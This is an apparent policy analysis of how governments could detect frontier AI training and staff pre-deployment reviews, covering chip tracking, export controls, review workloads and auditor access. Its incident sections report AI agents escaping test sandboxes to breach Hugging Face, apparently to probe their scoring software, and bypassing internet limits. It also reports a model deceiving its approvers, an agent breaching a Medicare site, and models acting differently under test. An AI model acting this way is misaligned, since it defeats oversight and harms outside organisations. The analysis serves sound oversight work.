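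Software can also infer what a job is from its power use, network traffic and load on the chips. In tests on ten kinds of model, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. This is evidence against Koonin's claim that training is indistinguishable from weather forecasting, at least when the customer isn't hiding anything. But where training is rare, false alarms would outnumber correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were AI training and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. Looking only at the largest jobs should remove most of the false alarms, since few other tasks occupy tens of thousands of AI chips for weeks.

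A developer that owns its machines has no provider to report it, and one that rents from several looks smaller to each of them unless they share information. A national authority could reduce the problem by requiring owners of large data centres to report as well.

Electricity use offers a check on what those owners report. Utilities meter large sites, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data centre. But some training runs use too little power to notice on a national grid. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, roughly as much as 120 American homes. A site drawing 70 megawatts is easy to find, but its power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study measures how often this method would raise a false alarm.

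Some governments are starting to combine these sources. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Keeping track of the chips

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record its owners from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Location checks would then test whether a chip is at its registered location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip is therefore at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres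 from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because busy networks also cause delay, so the proposal calls for several dozen servers around the world.

Nvidia now uses a version of this method. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips and Nvidia also plans physical inspections. The system depends on the cooperation of the companies it checks, and TechRadar reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply. The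 software is free, and daily.dev notes that its cryptographic check of a chip's integrity works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not the H100.

### What the American export controls have shown

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and its experience shows how well a rich government can track chips when it badly wants to. The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that split from a Chinese games company in 2023 and acquired about $2 billion of Nvidia's products for sites in Malaysia and Indonesia. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of New York Times reporting, describes an American official's visit to the Malaysian site in September 2024. Some of the equipment was still in its original boxes, and officials suspected that it would be shipped elsewhere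 after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence.

The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and checked with the Singaporean authorities in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month, but a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments for another eight months, according to New York Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia argues it had the department's permission, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms, on 23 November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026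 US Tech Policy Roundup*), 26 months after the site visit.

Officials had noticed the unusual purchases early, but the government took two years to act on its suspicion. One visit shows only where chips are on that day. Regular location checks would help with the evidence but wouldn't make a department decide faster.

The government knows far more about the legal chip trade than about smuggling. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records that list nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, although none had shipped by then. For smuggled chips there are only expert estimates, perhaps hundreds of thousands according to the Arabic account. Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief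 executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled. If the estimates are right, the smuggled chips could fill at least one cluster large enough for frontier training, provided someone gathered them in one place and powered them.

Foreign companies can get restricted computing by renting it as well as by smuggling chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule on such rentals that the Commerce Department released on 16 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to computing above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres. At full speed, 750 H100s would take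 five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than four years to reach 10²⁶, so the limit is well below what a customer would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Suppliers must ask who owns a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. For five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, shipments to American-owned companies can go without a licence if monthly reports list the parties, products and quantities. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models for companies in the restricted countries.

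This partly answers Koonin's objection that no national supervisor has power over developers abroad, since American law here applies to American technology in other countries. The rule's legal basis is uncertain, though. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. The rule is also meant to deny computing to particular countries, so it would not reveal an American company training an undeclared model in the United States.

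### Checking a rival state

International verification is harder because the state under inspection may be helping the developer hide. Koonin expects democracies to comply visibly with a treaty and closed states to comply only when it suits them. Inspectors would need evidence that does not depend on what the host state tells them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a way to produce such evidence, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Software on each chip would save copies of the model's parameters at intervals and compute a short digital fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's record of the training. They could also rerun short stretches of the training to check whether the recorded data and method produce the next saved copy. This would happen on computers that both sides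 trust, because cryptographic proofs that keep the model secret are still too slow for runs of this size.

Checking a fairly small random sample of chips can be enough to detect an undeclared run. If a fraction f of a country's chips took part in the run, a random sample of n chips misses all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. In a country with ten million AI chips, a run on 100,000 of them uses 1%, and checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run on 10,000 chips would require a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. But inspectors need a complete registry to sample from, because they can't find chips that were never registered. Shavit also left the design of a secure and efficient protocol to future work.

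Chips could instead count their own operations. H100s already contain counters that can do this, but they were designed for finding faults and are accessed through the chip's firmware. A more secure design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone breaks in. Another spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, which together would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. No working prototype of such metering exists. Developing it and then waiting for the new chips to spread would take an estimated five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 400 in that time.

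These designs would not have to resist every attack. A state laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors mainly need tampering to leave traces they can find later. A flaw introduced at the factory would be more serious because it would affect a whole production run. Some proposals would also let an outside authority slow or disable a chip, and countries that import chips are unlikely to give the United States that power. Requiring several governments to agree first might make this more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the arrangement in detail.

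Inspecting declared data centres needs no new technology. How small an undeclared cluster inspectors would have to find depends on the treaty's limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a strict draft agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²², and require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves a margin in case training methods become more efficient. They also fit into two ordinary servers and draw about 11 kilowatts, too little to be detected by satellite or by grid operators. A treaty with these limits would depend on a nearly complete count of the world's chips, which the Megaspeed case suggests is far off. A treaty that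 covered only clusters of 100,000 chips could rely much more on outside observation.

Koonin prefers narrow agreements, for instance against AI systems that design biological weapons, because the case for restraint is stronger and he expects verification to be easier. That expectation is doubtful, because a specialised biology model needs much less computing than a frontier model and so leaves less for an inspector to find.

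### Distributed training and open-weight models

Developers who do not come forward are easier to find when they train in one place. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates after every batch, which requires very fast connections and has kept large runs inside single sites. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately and combine their results occasionally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and at ordinary internet speeds. In one of these runs, INTELLECT-1, the groups synchronised once every 38 minutes.

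Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. It is unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier training. If they can, power readings and satellite images of single sites will become less useful, and no cloud company will see the whole run. But the total number of chips will not fall, so a registry would keep more of its value than outside observation. The November rule already counts linked data centres together. Some sceptics argue that governing AI computing would mean controlling distributed computing in general, which is unrealistic. That seems right for small models but premature for runs that still need tens of thousands of specialised chips.

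Registries and export rules also depend on chip production staying concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and assessments of its chips range from generations behind recent Western designs to nearly level with them. Very strict export controls could speed up that effort, which would weaken the tracking system the controls rely on.

Open-weight models are a problem even for an authority that finds every large training run in its territory. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, cites evidence that Chinese models have become competitive within months of leading American releases. With a lag this short, someone who wants a nearly frontier model in secret has little reason to train one. An authority can easily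 find published models, but it cannot see who has adapted them. If fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, adapting a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s can perform in twelve days.

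## Choosing when to review and staffing the reviews

An authority that knows about a model still has to decide when to examine it. An early review can prevent more harm, but reviewers have less evidence because they cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

| Point of review | What reviewers can know by then | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, data, security and testing, but not what the model will be able to do | Nothing involving this model |
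| During training | Test results from saved copies, which further training can change | Theft of a partly trained model; accidents during training |
| Before internal use | What the nearly finished model can do in short tests | The same, plus accidents during the developer's tests |
| Before release | Results of longer tests, the planned safeguards and the staff's experience with the model | Weeks or months of internal use, including work on the next model |
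| After a substantial change | How the public uses the model and what the developer has altered | Misuse or accidents among the public |

Governments have so far focused on reviewing models before release. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes an American framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, also tests models before their public release.

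This timing suits chatbots, which do little until somebody types a question. It suits agents less well, because they can do harm as soon as their developer switches them on. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out many steps without a person's approval, for instance by running commands on a computer.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the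 attack.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly and that malicious code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, this time during training, when an agent got past restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and by 25 September had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-assisted use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An Associated Press story that month instead linked the pause to agents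 that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Review at release would have come too late to prevent the September incident or the breach by Anthropic's internal model. Review before internal use might not have prevented the July attack either, because the agents broke out during the kind of test such a review would involve. In all three cases, the barrier between the model and the internet failed. An inspector can examine that barrier before training starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do. The inspector would ask which outside systems the machines can reach, who watches the logs and how quickly someone can stop a run. These checks would reduce the risk but not remove it. OpenAI had two months to strengthen its barriers after the July attack, and an agent still got past them in September.

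The companies were also slow to notice or report what had happened. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, and Anthropic made its disclosure more than three months after the earliest tests involved. An authority that relied on quarterly reports would learn of most incidents long after it could have helped contain them.

Government testers run the same risk as the companies. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI Systems* describes a recent test in which Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly tried to install malicious software and deceive the people who had to approve its actions, though nobody had told it to do either. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. A central reviewer that tests every dangerous model therefore needs barriers at least as good as those it requires of developers.

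Review at release is still necessary. The known incidents affected a small number of organisations, and the developers could switch their agents off. A released model reaches millions of people, including criminals, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. The incidents are a reason to add earlier checks, which would give reviewers more work.

### Internal use and later changes

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a company's internal use of its models as well as its products, because a model can cause harm without leaving the company. They also warn against judging a model in isolation, since the risk depends on the surrounding software, the computers and how the company makes decisions.

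The start of internal use is hard to define because developers test saved copies of a model throughout training. Requiring approval before anyone ran the model would keep interrupting that work. A more workable rule might require approval before the model can first act on anything outside its test environment, such as the company's own code or the internet. Before approval, the developer could still test the model but could not have it work on improving its successor.

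Waiting for approval before using a new model internally would slow development, because staff want to use each model to build the next one. That use is also a good reason for a review, since a flaw in the model could carry over into later ones. An authority could reduce the delay by approving a company's barriers and monitoring in advance, then inspecting them regularly. Each new model would then need only a shorter check that it fits within the approved arrangements.

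Changes after release can also make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They recommend that auditors write down the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true. For example, an approval that assumed a model could not browse the web would lapse when the developer added a browser. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, with reviews after a new release or serious incident and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

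A rule based only on extra training compute would miss the addition of the browser, which requires no training. New tools, longer unsupervised operation and weaker safeguards should also count as substantial changes. Repairs should be exempt from prior approval, because otherwise a fix for a faulty safeguard would wait in the same queue as a new product. The authority could let developers install repairs immediately and report them the same day, although some would be tempted to describe ordinary updates as repairs.

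### How many reviews would be open at once

The average number of open reviews equals the number of submissions per day multiplied by the days each review takes. If each review takes 30 days, 24 submissions a year would mean about 2 open reviews on average (24 × 30 ÷ 365), and 300 would mean about 25. Twenty-four submissions is close to the 23 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for 2027. Three hundred is how many submissions 25 models would produce in a year if each had one reviewable change a month.

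Suppose each review occupies ten specialists full time, two each for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, safeguards, and the company's own security. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in May 2026 that a technical post in a government testing centre costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads such as buildings and administration. It added 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% of that same total for computing. The table uses these figures and assumes one support worker for every eight specialists, which is within IFP's range.

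| Submissions a year | Days per review | Average open reviews | Specialists needed | Approximate annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 2.0 | 20 | $10 million |
| 24 | 90 | 5.9 | 59 | $30 million |
| 300 | 30 | 24.7 | 247 | $126 million |
| 300 | 90 | 74.0 | 740 | $378 million |

An authority that hired only enough staff for its average workload would often fall behind, because submissions don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, an authority with an average of two open reviews would have four or more about 14% of the time. It would need four teams, twice the average, to have enough staff 95% of the time. With an average of 25 open reviews, it would need about 33 teams, a third more than the average. Small authorities therefore need proportionally more spare staff. Developers also tend to answer each other's releases, which makes the peaks higher than they would be if submissions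 arrived at random.

Reviewing some submissions in more depth than others would save far more than efficient scheduling. Suppose 24 of the 300 submissions are new models that get 60 days of review each, and the other 276 are updates that get three. The average number of open reviews falls from 25 to about 6, which requires 62 specialists, even though the new models get twice as long. The saving depends on sorting the updates correctly, which will be hardest for small, targeted fine-tuning.

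### The reviewers that exist today

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to the required size. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies. It also has priority access to government computing worth over £1.5 billion. Working full time on reviews in teams of ten, 100 specialists could handle about 120 thirty-day reviews a year, but the institute's staff also research safeguards and advise ministers. They give developers their findings but do not approve or ban models, so they don't have to justify refusals.

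The American equivalent is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This would just cover the first row of the table if CAISI did nothing else. Its output is respectable for its size. Tillipman reports that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, under agreements that began in 2024, or about 20 a year, which is close to the lower caseload. But nobody had to wait for CAISI's permission, so its staff could choose how thoroughly to examine each model and when to stop.

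IFP put CAISI's annual funding at about $15 million, including a government loan. It estimated that a limited centre would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million, which would also pay for writing standards, studying foreign models and working with industry. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill offers $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at the hearing covered by FedScoop that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million.

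CAISI's condition has worsened while politicians have discussed giving it more money. In April 2026, the White House asked its new director, Collin Burns, to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor left after three months. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, though it continued testing internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

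By November the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent director. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cites two former officials who said the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others hope the connection will bring more money. The careers page of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISSI, describes a Frontier Assessment team that builds quick, large-scale evaluations but "is not hiring at this time".

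A larger budget would not immediately produce reviewers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House hearing that people with the right skills can easily earn more in industry. He wants them to join the government for limited "tours of duty". Most suitable candidates have worked for the companies under review. The chief scientist and research director of Britain's institute had previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The removal of Burns suggests that similar experience can count against a candidate in Washington, which further limits the pool.

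Other American agencies cannot easily make up the difference. The executive order relies partly on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but the Brennan Center for Justice reports that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. IFP notes that the agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

The European Commission said in 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. The office also has much to do besides testing frontier models. Even if half the staff were technical reviewers, they could handle about seven reviews at a time under the same assumptions. This is enough for new frontier models but not for hundreds of updates.

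The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medicines, works on a different scale. In May, an economic adviser to the president suggested that future AI models might have to be proven safe "just like an FDA drug", but the chief of staff backed away from the idea the same evening (Bailey, 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*).

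The FDA's drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and employs several thousand people, though many of them work on generic medicines, factories and side effects. It aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application for filing. If AI reviews also took ten months, 24 submissions a year would mean 20 open reviews, 200 specialists and a cost of about $102 million. The drug industry pays much of the FDA's review costs through fees. In fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, and charging the same for 24 AI models would raise $103 million. Frontier developers could easily afford that, so money need not prevent central review, though hiring and training 200 specialists would take longer than collecting the fees.

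### The length of a review

A ten-month review would be hard to reconcile with the speed of AI development. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two newer models then beat this trend. At a steady doubling every 4.7 months, task length grows by about 16% during a 30-day review and more than fourfold during a ten-month one. By the end of the longer review, the developer would probably be using a much more capable model internally than the one under review.

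New versions can also quickly make test results outdated. Help Net Security reported the institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview on 14 May. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Mythos 5 on 9 June, 26 days later, and had released Mythos 5.1 by September. Reviewers could still have spent 30 days on each version if Anthropic had submitted it before announcing it, but they would have had little time to learn from one version before starting on the next.

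National reviews take longer still if they happen one after another. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. According to the British institute, Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it was released. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by 12 October British staff were again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Two 30-day reviews take 60 days in sequence but 30 in parallel. If governments accepted each other's results, they could also divide the tests instead of repeating them.

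### The cost of thorough testing

A short review can still be thorough if the authority buys enough computing to run many tests at once. But tests run on a small computing budget can make a model look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute warned in July that people should always interpret an estimate of cyber risk in light of the computing budget used to produce it, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

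Repeated attempts are one reason. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, an authority that ran ten attempts would have only about a 3% chance of seeing them all fail. If the authority ran only three to save money, it would have about a 34% chance of seeing them all fail and concluding that the model could not complete the attack.

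Longer attempts are the other large expense. IFP's $84 million centre would have roughly $5.7 million a year for computing, or about $240,000 for each of 24 reviews. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would buy about 3,800 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, the limit the British institute set per task. This is enough for ten attempts at each of 380 tasks. If a determined attacker would spend 100 million tokens on a task, the same money would cover ten attempts of that length at each of nine tasks. Developers could provide the computing for free, either voluntarily or because a licensing law required it, but the authority would still need to control how its tests run.

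Rebuilding tests may cost more than running them. IFP budgets $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. It expects that evaluation suites can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free their builders for other work. But in the British tests, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on almost every attempt at the longest tasks in a limited cyber suite, so those tasks can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even more capable one. A reviewer of frontier models should therefore expect to keep most of its test builders.

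Outside firms can take on part of this work. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI, and reported scores for about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that this was the first test from a partnership announced in February 2025. Once the questions exist, a contractor can test another model quickly and cheaply. But the first test took 20 months to arrive, which is a long wait, so a central reviewer would need several contractors working on different risks at once.

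### Using AI tools to keep pace

Reading through what an agent did is among the most labour-intensive parts of a review. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the correct flight, for example, may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. IFP says that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

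Suppose a review covers 100 tasks with ten attempts each, and each attempt leaves 200 pages of records. At 40 pages an hour, reading all 200,000 pages takes 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 31 people, three times the staff assumed for the entire review. Reviewers will therefore have to use AI tools to read most of the records. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible.

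An AI reader could save a lot of work. Suppose five of the 1,000 records contain something serious, and it catches 95% of such records while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 25 records, which one person could read in less than a month. But even if its mistakes were independent, it would have a 23% chance of missing at least one of the five.

Somebody therefore has to check the tool. If people read 300 randomly chosen records that it did not flag and find nothing serious, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged records contain something serious. That could still leave nine serious records undiscovered. Reading the sample takes 1,500 hours, or about nine people working for a month. Reading both the sample and the flagged records would take about ten people instead of 31, so automation would cut the reading by two thirds in this example,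 much less than if people read only the 25 flagged records.

Reviewers could check the tool with less work by adding records with known problems and counting how many it finds. They would need to keep making new examples, because a tool that detects last year's forms of deception may miss those of a new model. A tool built on the model it examines, or on a closely related one, might also miss the same problems that model misses, so the authority should use tools from more than one developer.

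The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to rely on automatic scoring alone. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. A capable model may therefore try to influence the software that grades it. The authority would have to run its scoring tools on machines the model cannot reach, and its staff would have to examine the most serious cases themselves.

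## Getting the information a reviewer needs

An authority with enough time and staff would still depend on the developer for much of what it needs to know. Reviewers can question a model themselves, but they won't learn from its answers what went into its training, what an unreleased version is doing inside the company, or why managers decided to release the model.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Why it matters | Who holds the information |
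|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | It may have dangerous abilities or habits | The developer, users and outside testers each have part of it |
| Parameters (also called weights) and internal workings | Tests on them can bring out abilities that ordinary use does not | The developer; anyone, if the model is open-weight |
| Training data and process | They suggest which faults to look for | The developer and its data suppliers |
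| Safeguards | A determined user may get round them | The developer's safety staff |
| Internal uses | An unreleased model can do harm inside or outside the company | The developer, often in logs that nobody has read |
| Security | Outsiders may steal or alter the model | The developer, its cloud company and hired security testers |
| How the company made its decisions | Managers may have ignored warnings or their own rules | Executives, directors and employees |

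For most of these items, the developer knows far more than the authority (what economists call an information asymmetry) and has a financial interest in presenting its model favorably. A legal power to demand documents helps only if officials know which documents to ask for, and what they receive can go out of date within weeks. Some of the information doesn't exist yet, for example when nobody has tested whether a model can attack an industrial control system.

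### The Medicare breach

A developer may also not know what its own models have done. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, on 10 September.

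The breach therefore went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to report it. The company emailed its report to an address for tips from the public, where agency staff first saw it a day and a half later. The staff took the website offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened. The government's handling accounted for nine of those days. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

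Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report a breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

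Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. But a deadline that ran from when a company confirmed an incident would have done little here, because OpenAI's reason for waiting was that it was still confirming the facts. The deadline would have to run from the first reasonable suspicion. Even then, it would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the breach.

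Finding such incidents sooner means searching the logs, which is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records, using some 7,000 dedicated chips. At that rate, the $10 million annual budget of the American government's testing unit would pay for 20 days. A central reviewer could not repeat the search, but it could set the method, check samples of the records itself, and require the developer to carry out the full search.

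### Querying a model and looking inside it

Most outside testers have only been able to send a model questions and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. With white-box access, testers can examine all the parameters, see the numbers the network computes as it runs, and train the model further. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for access to everything else about a model's development, including its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

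They argue that querying alone can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out. A model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers choose the ones that seem relevant and may miss a fault that only an odd input triggers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With access to token probabilities, they could calculate the chance of a particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but only for answers they had thought to check.

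White-box access also helps testers find faults more efficiently. They can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and a program can use this to move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. Testers who can only query the model have to guess these effects or estimate them from a very large number of answers. People used full access to open models to develop several of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed.

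Further training can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed in a model but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A reviewer who can retrain a model in this way learns what someone who stole a copy could do with it.

Testers can also look for evidence in the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Questioning the model can only produce examples of it pandering or not pandering. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if a separate program could not tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, since the program may miss information that is there. For now, being able to train the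 model further is probably a better reason to demand deep access than being able to interpret its workings.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that querying is the minimum necessary, because querying produces evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system's design, and exposes fewer secrets than deeper access. The paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since some models behave differently when they detect a test. Otherwise the two positions are compatible, because every review needs querying but a review meant to rule out a danger needs more than that.

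Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, turn this into three levels that also cover information and time. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access and substantial information for large gains in ability, and white-box access and comprehensive information when, for example, a decision to release the model depends on the results. Under central review, that decision always depends on the results, so by this reasoning an authority would need white-box access to every new frontier model.

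Testers today get much less. Charnock and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code does not define the term. The AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from a developer and, if they are not enough, access to the model and its source code.

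Even simple querying can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that limited testers to very few queries, updated a model halfway through an evaluation, or substituted a weaker version without notice when their machines were busy. An authority would need a fixed copy of the model and a way to check that customers receive the same one.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent three weeks querying a model and one who spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The dates and costs in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

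| Level | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system shows no glaring dangers under standard tests | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000–$600,000 per audit |
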